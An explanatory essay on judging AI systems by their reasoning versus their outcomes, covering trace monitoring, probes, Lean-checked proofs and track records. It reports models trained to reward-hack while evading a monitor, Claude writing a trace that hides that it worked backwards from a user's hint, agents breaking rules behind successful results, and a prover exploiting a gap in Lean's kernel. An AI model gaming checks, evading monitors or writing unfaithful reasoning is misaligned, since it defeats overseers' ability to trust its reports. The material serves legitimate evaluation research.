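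Other kinds of pressure can degrade traces. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* mentions a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a KL penalty, which keeps a model's output close to that of an earlier version, made traces unfaithful. Developers also shorten traces to save money. When Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to write less, its reasoning on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a judge's rating of completeness and readability.

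### Training a model to write informative traces

Anwar and colleagues tried to reverse such damage without telling the model what a monitor looks for. They reward a trace if it helps to predict what the model does next. For each task, they sample several traces and outputs, then compare how probable an output is after its own trace with its average probability after all of them:

reward = log(probability after its own trace ÷ average probability)

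Suppose a model writes a program that just stores the expected test results. If the program has probability 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If all four traces are vague and the program has probability 0.3 after each, the reward is log(0.3/0.3), or 0. (The actual formula also divides by the length of the output.) Another part of the training penalises changes in what the model does after a given trace, which discourages inventing a private code.

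They tested this on a small Qwen model they had first trained to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor. A solution counted as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the model hacked | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Tasks it solved properly | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Hacks that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
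| False alarms among other solutions | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Undetected hacks fell from about 85 per 100 tasks to about 17, mostly because the model hacked less often. The monitor still missed 63% of the remaining hacks. On a model that hacked once in 1,000 tasks, a monitor with the same error rates would raise about 39 false alarms for each real hack and would probably miss the real one.

The method is also subject to the regress that arises when developers train on a process measure. A model might learn to write informative traces in general but still be able to conceal its reasoning when doing so is advantageous. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can rule this out.

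### From a probe to a causal intervention

A model's internal activity is harder to read than its written reasoning, but it may contain information that the written reasoning omits. Overseers usually start with a probe, which can show that the activity contains particular information but not that the model uses it.

Even that limited conclusion depends on good labels. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether Gemma would ignore a planted error, correct it or follow it. One probe's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 75.0% when they labelled the cases more carefully. The original labels had partly reflected the type of planted error, so the probe could score well by recognising the type instead of predicting Gemma's response.

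Jia and Mu next added the probe's direction to Gemma's activity while it wrote 11,556 continuations. This did not change how the model handled the error at any layer or strength they tried. Using eight directions together changed the outcome in about 25% of the cases where the model would have followed the error. As with the essay scorers, these results may mean only that the researchers had found the wrong directions.

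If intervening on some internal activity changes the output as predicted, and equally strong interventions in unrelated directions don't, the overseer can conclude that the activity helps produce the behaviour in cases like those tested. Other parts of the model may also contribute, and the same activity may do something different in other situations.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Park et al., 2026) describes an experiment with two probes of a model's internal activity. The researchers trained one to predict the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and the other to predict the answer the model would choose. The two predictions could differ, so the model's activity sometimes contained information about the correct answer when its output was wrong. When the researchers shifted the activity to make the second probe's prediction match the first's, they closed this gap between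 the model's internal information and its output.

The second probe had therefore found activity that influences the choice. But it is less clear that the model "knew" the answer in any stronger sense. Copying the right answer into that activity should help the model choose correctly wherever the answer comes from, so the intervention doesn't show that the model had been using the information the first probe detected.

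### The same written steps from two mechanisms

Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer case in 2025 with the method they had used on 36 + 59. One of the two problems they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku was to take the square root of 0.64, multiply it by five and round down. The model wrote that the root was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4, and their map of its internal features showed it doing these steps in that order.

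The other problem replaced the square root with the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't calculate. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4. This time, the map showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's 4 to find a number that would give 4 when multiplied by 5.

A monitor reading both traces would have seen the same multiplication and answer. The hint in the prompt might have made the second trace suspicious, but only the internal evidence showed how the model had used the hint.

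Jia and Mu note that this kind of tracing is labour-intensive and covers only individual examples. Trace monitoring is far cheaper. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge 10,276 traces, or about half a cent each. An overseer can therefore monitor every trace and save detailed internal analysis for the few cases where a wrong conclusion would do the most harm.

### Comparing the process measures

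The other process measures also differ in what they can detect and how much work they take.

| Measure | What it detects | Best evidence that it helped | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rules | Correct answers that come with an unintended rule | Beger and colleagues found unintended or incorrect rules behind about 27% of o3's correct grids | People have to grade each rule | The model may not have used the rule it stated |
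| Altered items | Reliance on details that shouldn't matter | GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on varied letter-string puzzles that gave people no trouble | New items and a human comparison | It finds only the shortcuts that someone thinks to test |
| Error patterns | Different weaknesses behind similar scores, and mistakes that several models share | Hossain and colleagues found that three leading judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones | Many questions with trusted answers, including enough that the models get wrong | Different mechanisms can make the same mistakes |
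| Action logs | Broken rules and false reports behind a correct result | Cao and colleagues found violations in 27% of GPT-5's successes and up to 78% of Mistral's | A judge for every log, and people to check the judge | The judge can miss violations, and the log may not show why the agent acted |
| Reasoning traces | Plans and influences that the answer doesn't mention | In *CoT Monitoring*, reading traces could catch far more reward hacking than watching actions and outputs | Little per trace, but people have to investigate false alarms | Traces omit influences, and training pressure can make them less informative |
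| Internal measurements | Information and steps that the model doesn't report | Lindsey and colleagues found a model working backwards from a hint | Access to the model and many hours of skilled work | A probe can read information the model doesn't use, and an intervention can miss the relevant activity |

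## When the outcome alone is enough

Process measures take time and money, and sometimes an evaluator can do without them. Suppose Ben says that 8,051 isn't prime because it equals 83 × 97. One multiplication shows that he is right, whether he tried one prime after another, noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², or copied the answer from Anna.

### Human-like and sound

People who ask whether a system "really" has an ability may want its mechanism to be human-like, or they may want it to be sound, meaning it works for reasons that hold in new cases. These demands often conflict. Some children subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. They get 58 − 17 right but answer 45 for 52 − 17, when the correct answer is 35. Their method is human but unsound, while Chloe's halving and doubling would be sound even if no person had ever used it.

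Gemini 2.5 Pro used both kinds of unfamiliar rule on the ConceptARC puzzles. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid on the test, because the numbers were arbitrary labels. Gemini's edge-of-the-grid rule for inside and outside was also unintended, but sound. Beger and colleagues say they don't consider unintended rules incorrect, only mismatched with humanlike abstraction.

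Some systems are meant to behave like people. A chess program that imitates club players has to make their mistakes, and a reviewer who looks for errors where people make them needs a system that makes errors in the same places. Most users only need the system to be sound, and a user who can check every result may not need even that.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and what came before. On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. There was no paper, only Lean code (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). A day later, the Lean community announced its "full confidence"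 in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

The community could be so confident because the kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who or what wrote it. An evaluator has to estimate how often a system with a poor method would get the same exam score, but doesn't need a similar estimate for a proof, because the kernel should reject even one bad step among 17 million lines. The theorem is equally true whether Claude found the argument by something like insight or by trial and error on a huge scale.

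Written proofs without this check are less secure. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, all from the group without code. This count comes from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who also proposed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026) describes how the Riemann proof met them:

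1. Does the formal statement say what the mathematicians meant? Alpöge proved a version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and that experts had checked repeatedly.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, although it needs about 100 gigabytes of memory.
3. Does the code quietly change a definition or add an assumption? The community wrote out the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement.
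4. Could the kernel be wrong? Several independently written kernels checked the whole proof. One accepted it in under 28 minutes, and another needed just over three.

None of these questions is about how Claude works.

### Whether the theorem is the one announced

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for the first question, and quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, was a harder one. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. It gave the proof to a committee of five experts, who withheld it while they checked the definitions and the statement. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that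 the constructed object was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

A statement can also be wrong in a way that makes it trivial to prove. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number *n* above 2 is the sum of two primes, *p* and *q*. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. If someone writes the condition as (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0 instead of *p* + *q* = *n*, then 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) planted a defect of this kind. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it was valid for the statement as written, even though that statement was not the intended one.

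A human expert can usually spot such a slip in a few lines, but the definitions behind a statement may be much longer. Buzzard estimates that one formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all of the most intricate of them. He found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

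### When the prover finds a hole in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug.

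Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. Paulson, who has long worked on proof software, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. But two days later de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Second checkers therefore do help, but less against a prover that can search for an invalid proof that both the kernel and the second checker accept, much as a panel of AI judges helps less when the judges make the same mistakes.

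Studying the prover's reasoning might have revealed the trick, but improving the checker protects against every prover. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming the underlying set theory is consistent. A bug in the software used to build that kernel could still cause errors, so the developers also made a version in another programming language.

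### What people learn from a checked proof

A Lean proof and the written proof published with it may be different arguments. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) identifies such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. An AI system translating a written argument into Lean succeeds if the code compiles, so it may change the argument to make the code compile. The Lean proof can then establish the theorem even though the written proof has a gap. A reader therefore can't take the Lean proof as confirmation of the written one, just as a correct grid doesn't confirm the rule a model states for it.

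The Riemann proof still lacks a complete human explanation, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, partly so that they can use the same ideas elsewhere. For that, they need an argument they can follow, but they don't need to know how Claude came up with it.

### A long record

Forecasters can check a hurricane forecast within days by comparing it with the storm's actual path. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) reports that, by early September, the model had also predicted the paths of the 2026 season's storms better than the US National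 Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the official ones.

That record is a good reason for forecasters to give the model's predicted paths a lot of weight, whether or not it represents the atmosphere as a meteorologist would. A storm doesn't change course because of a forecast, and each new storm tests the model again. The record covers only half a season, and it is weaker evidence about a storm unlike earlier ones. But human forecasters still issue the official forecast and can compare the model with others, so one bad prediction needn't decide whether a town evacuates.

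Driverless cars are a less clear-cut case. Fortune (November 2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Although the company did the analysis itself, this is substantial evidence that a passenger is safer with Waymo than with a human driver on the same kinds of road.

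But on 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so these events didn't add to the count of injury crashes, even though driving into a closure can endanger workers on foot behind the cones. The cars also share software, so one car's mistake, unlike a human driver's, may recur across the fleet.

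Even Waymo's 270 million miles provide little evidence about very rare events. Suppose human drivers cause a certain kind of disaster once every 100 million miles. Over 270 million miles, they would cause 2.7 on average. An equally dangerous fleet would still have a chance of e<sup>−2.7</sup>, or about 7%, of causing none.

California left the cars on city streets, which seems reasonable given both kinds of evidence. To decide when they can return to freeways, a regulator needs to know why they entered the closure. Cars that failed to detect the cones need a different repair from cars that detected but misinterpreted them, and the crash rate is the same in both cases.

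### The charge of anthropocentric bias

So far, the risk has been giving models too much credit. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers also give them too little, in two ways. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is treating any substantive difference from the human strategy as evidence that a model's solution isn't general, even if the model does as well as people or better. "Auxiliary oversight" is assuming that a failed test always means the model lacks the ability, when something else about the test may have caused the failure.

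One example comes from Hu and Frank, who tested whether models distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two. The question requires the model to judge grammar explicitly, which is a separate skill from following the rule. In another example, someone needed larger jars for some glow sticks, and an experimental model was asked what was too big. Its top answer was "jars" at first, but changed to "glow sticks" when the model could do more internal computation before answering.

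Researchers may also compare models with an idealised person, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how this could happen in grammar tests, if researchers demanded near-perfect scores from models but dismissed people's errors as slips.

Human answers can even be the wrong standard. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished physics problems. GPT-6 Astra's answers matched the human solutions on nearly 90% of them. When the researchers showed it those solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in the human work, and it turned out to have solved 49 of the 50 problems.

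The charge of bias weakens several kinds of argument. An unintended rule on an ARC puzzle doesn't show a lack of ability unless the rule fails on new cases. Errors in applying a concept don't set models apart from people if nobody has given people the same task. The evidence from altered letter-string puzzles also becomes less clear. Some of these puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, and defenders of the models replied that solving them required counting positions, which the models did badly without software. People also have to keep count, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet as they go, so shuffling may simply have made the puzzles harder for models than for people.

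The objection does not affect arguments about failures by the task's own standards. KataGo's blind spot loses games of Go, and Mistral, selling tickets, charged a customer three times the agreed amount. A person who did the same would be equally at fault. The objection also does not weaken the case against inferring equal mechanisms from equal scores. A teacher can give Chloe full credit for multiplication and still be wrong to assume that she splits numbers into tens and units.

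A critic could object that people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language, and that models learned from human text, so human thinking is the natural standard. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a starting point for deciding what to look for, but not as a requirement. If the definition of an ability included the biology behind it, no computer could have that ability, and testing computers for it would be pointless.

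### Conditions under which an outcome suffices

An evaluator can judge whether to rely on an outcome measure by looking at four conditions.

| Condition | A case that meets it | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can check the whole result | A Lean proof of a statement that experts have verified | An airline booking, if the check covers only the database and not what the agent told the customer |
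| New cases resemble the recorded ones | Ordinary hurricane tracks | A car that meets an unfamiliar road closure |
| The worst plausible failure is tolerable | A Go program that reviews a club's games | A system that sets drug doses with nobody checking them |
| Nobody gains by raising the score without improving the result | A weather forecast scored against the storm's actual path | An essay grader whose preferences students know |

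A complete check can be almost enough on its own, because it covers the result that someone is about to use. It then hardly matters whether the case resembles past ones, and a wrong answer does little harm if the check catches it in time. The exception is a checker with gaps, since a system that gains from passing may find them. A record of past results never covers the next case, so an evaluator who relies on one needs all three of the other conditions to hold. If one of them fails, the evaluator has to find out how the system gets its results or limit what it is allowed to do.

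The conditions can also stop holding. If a city started awarding taxi licences to the fleets with the fewest reported injury crashes, operators would have a reason to keep crashes out of the reports, and the same reported crash rate would be weaker evidence of safe driving.
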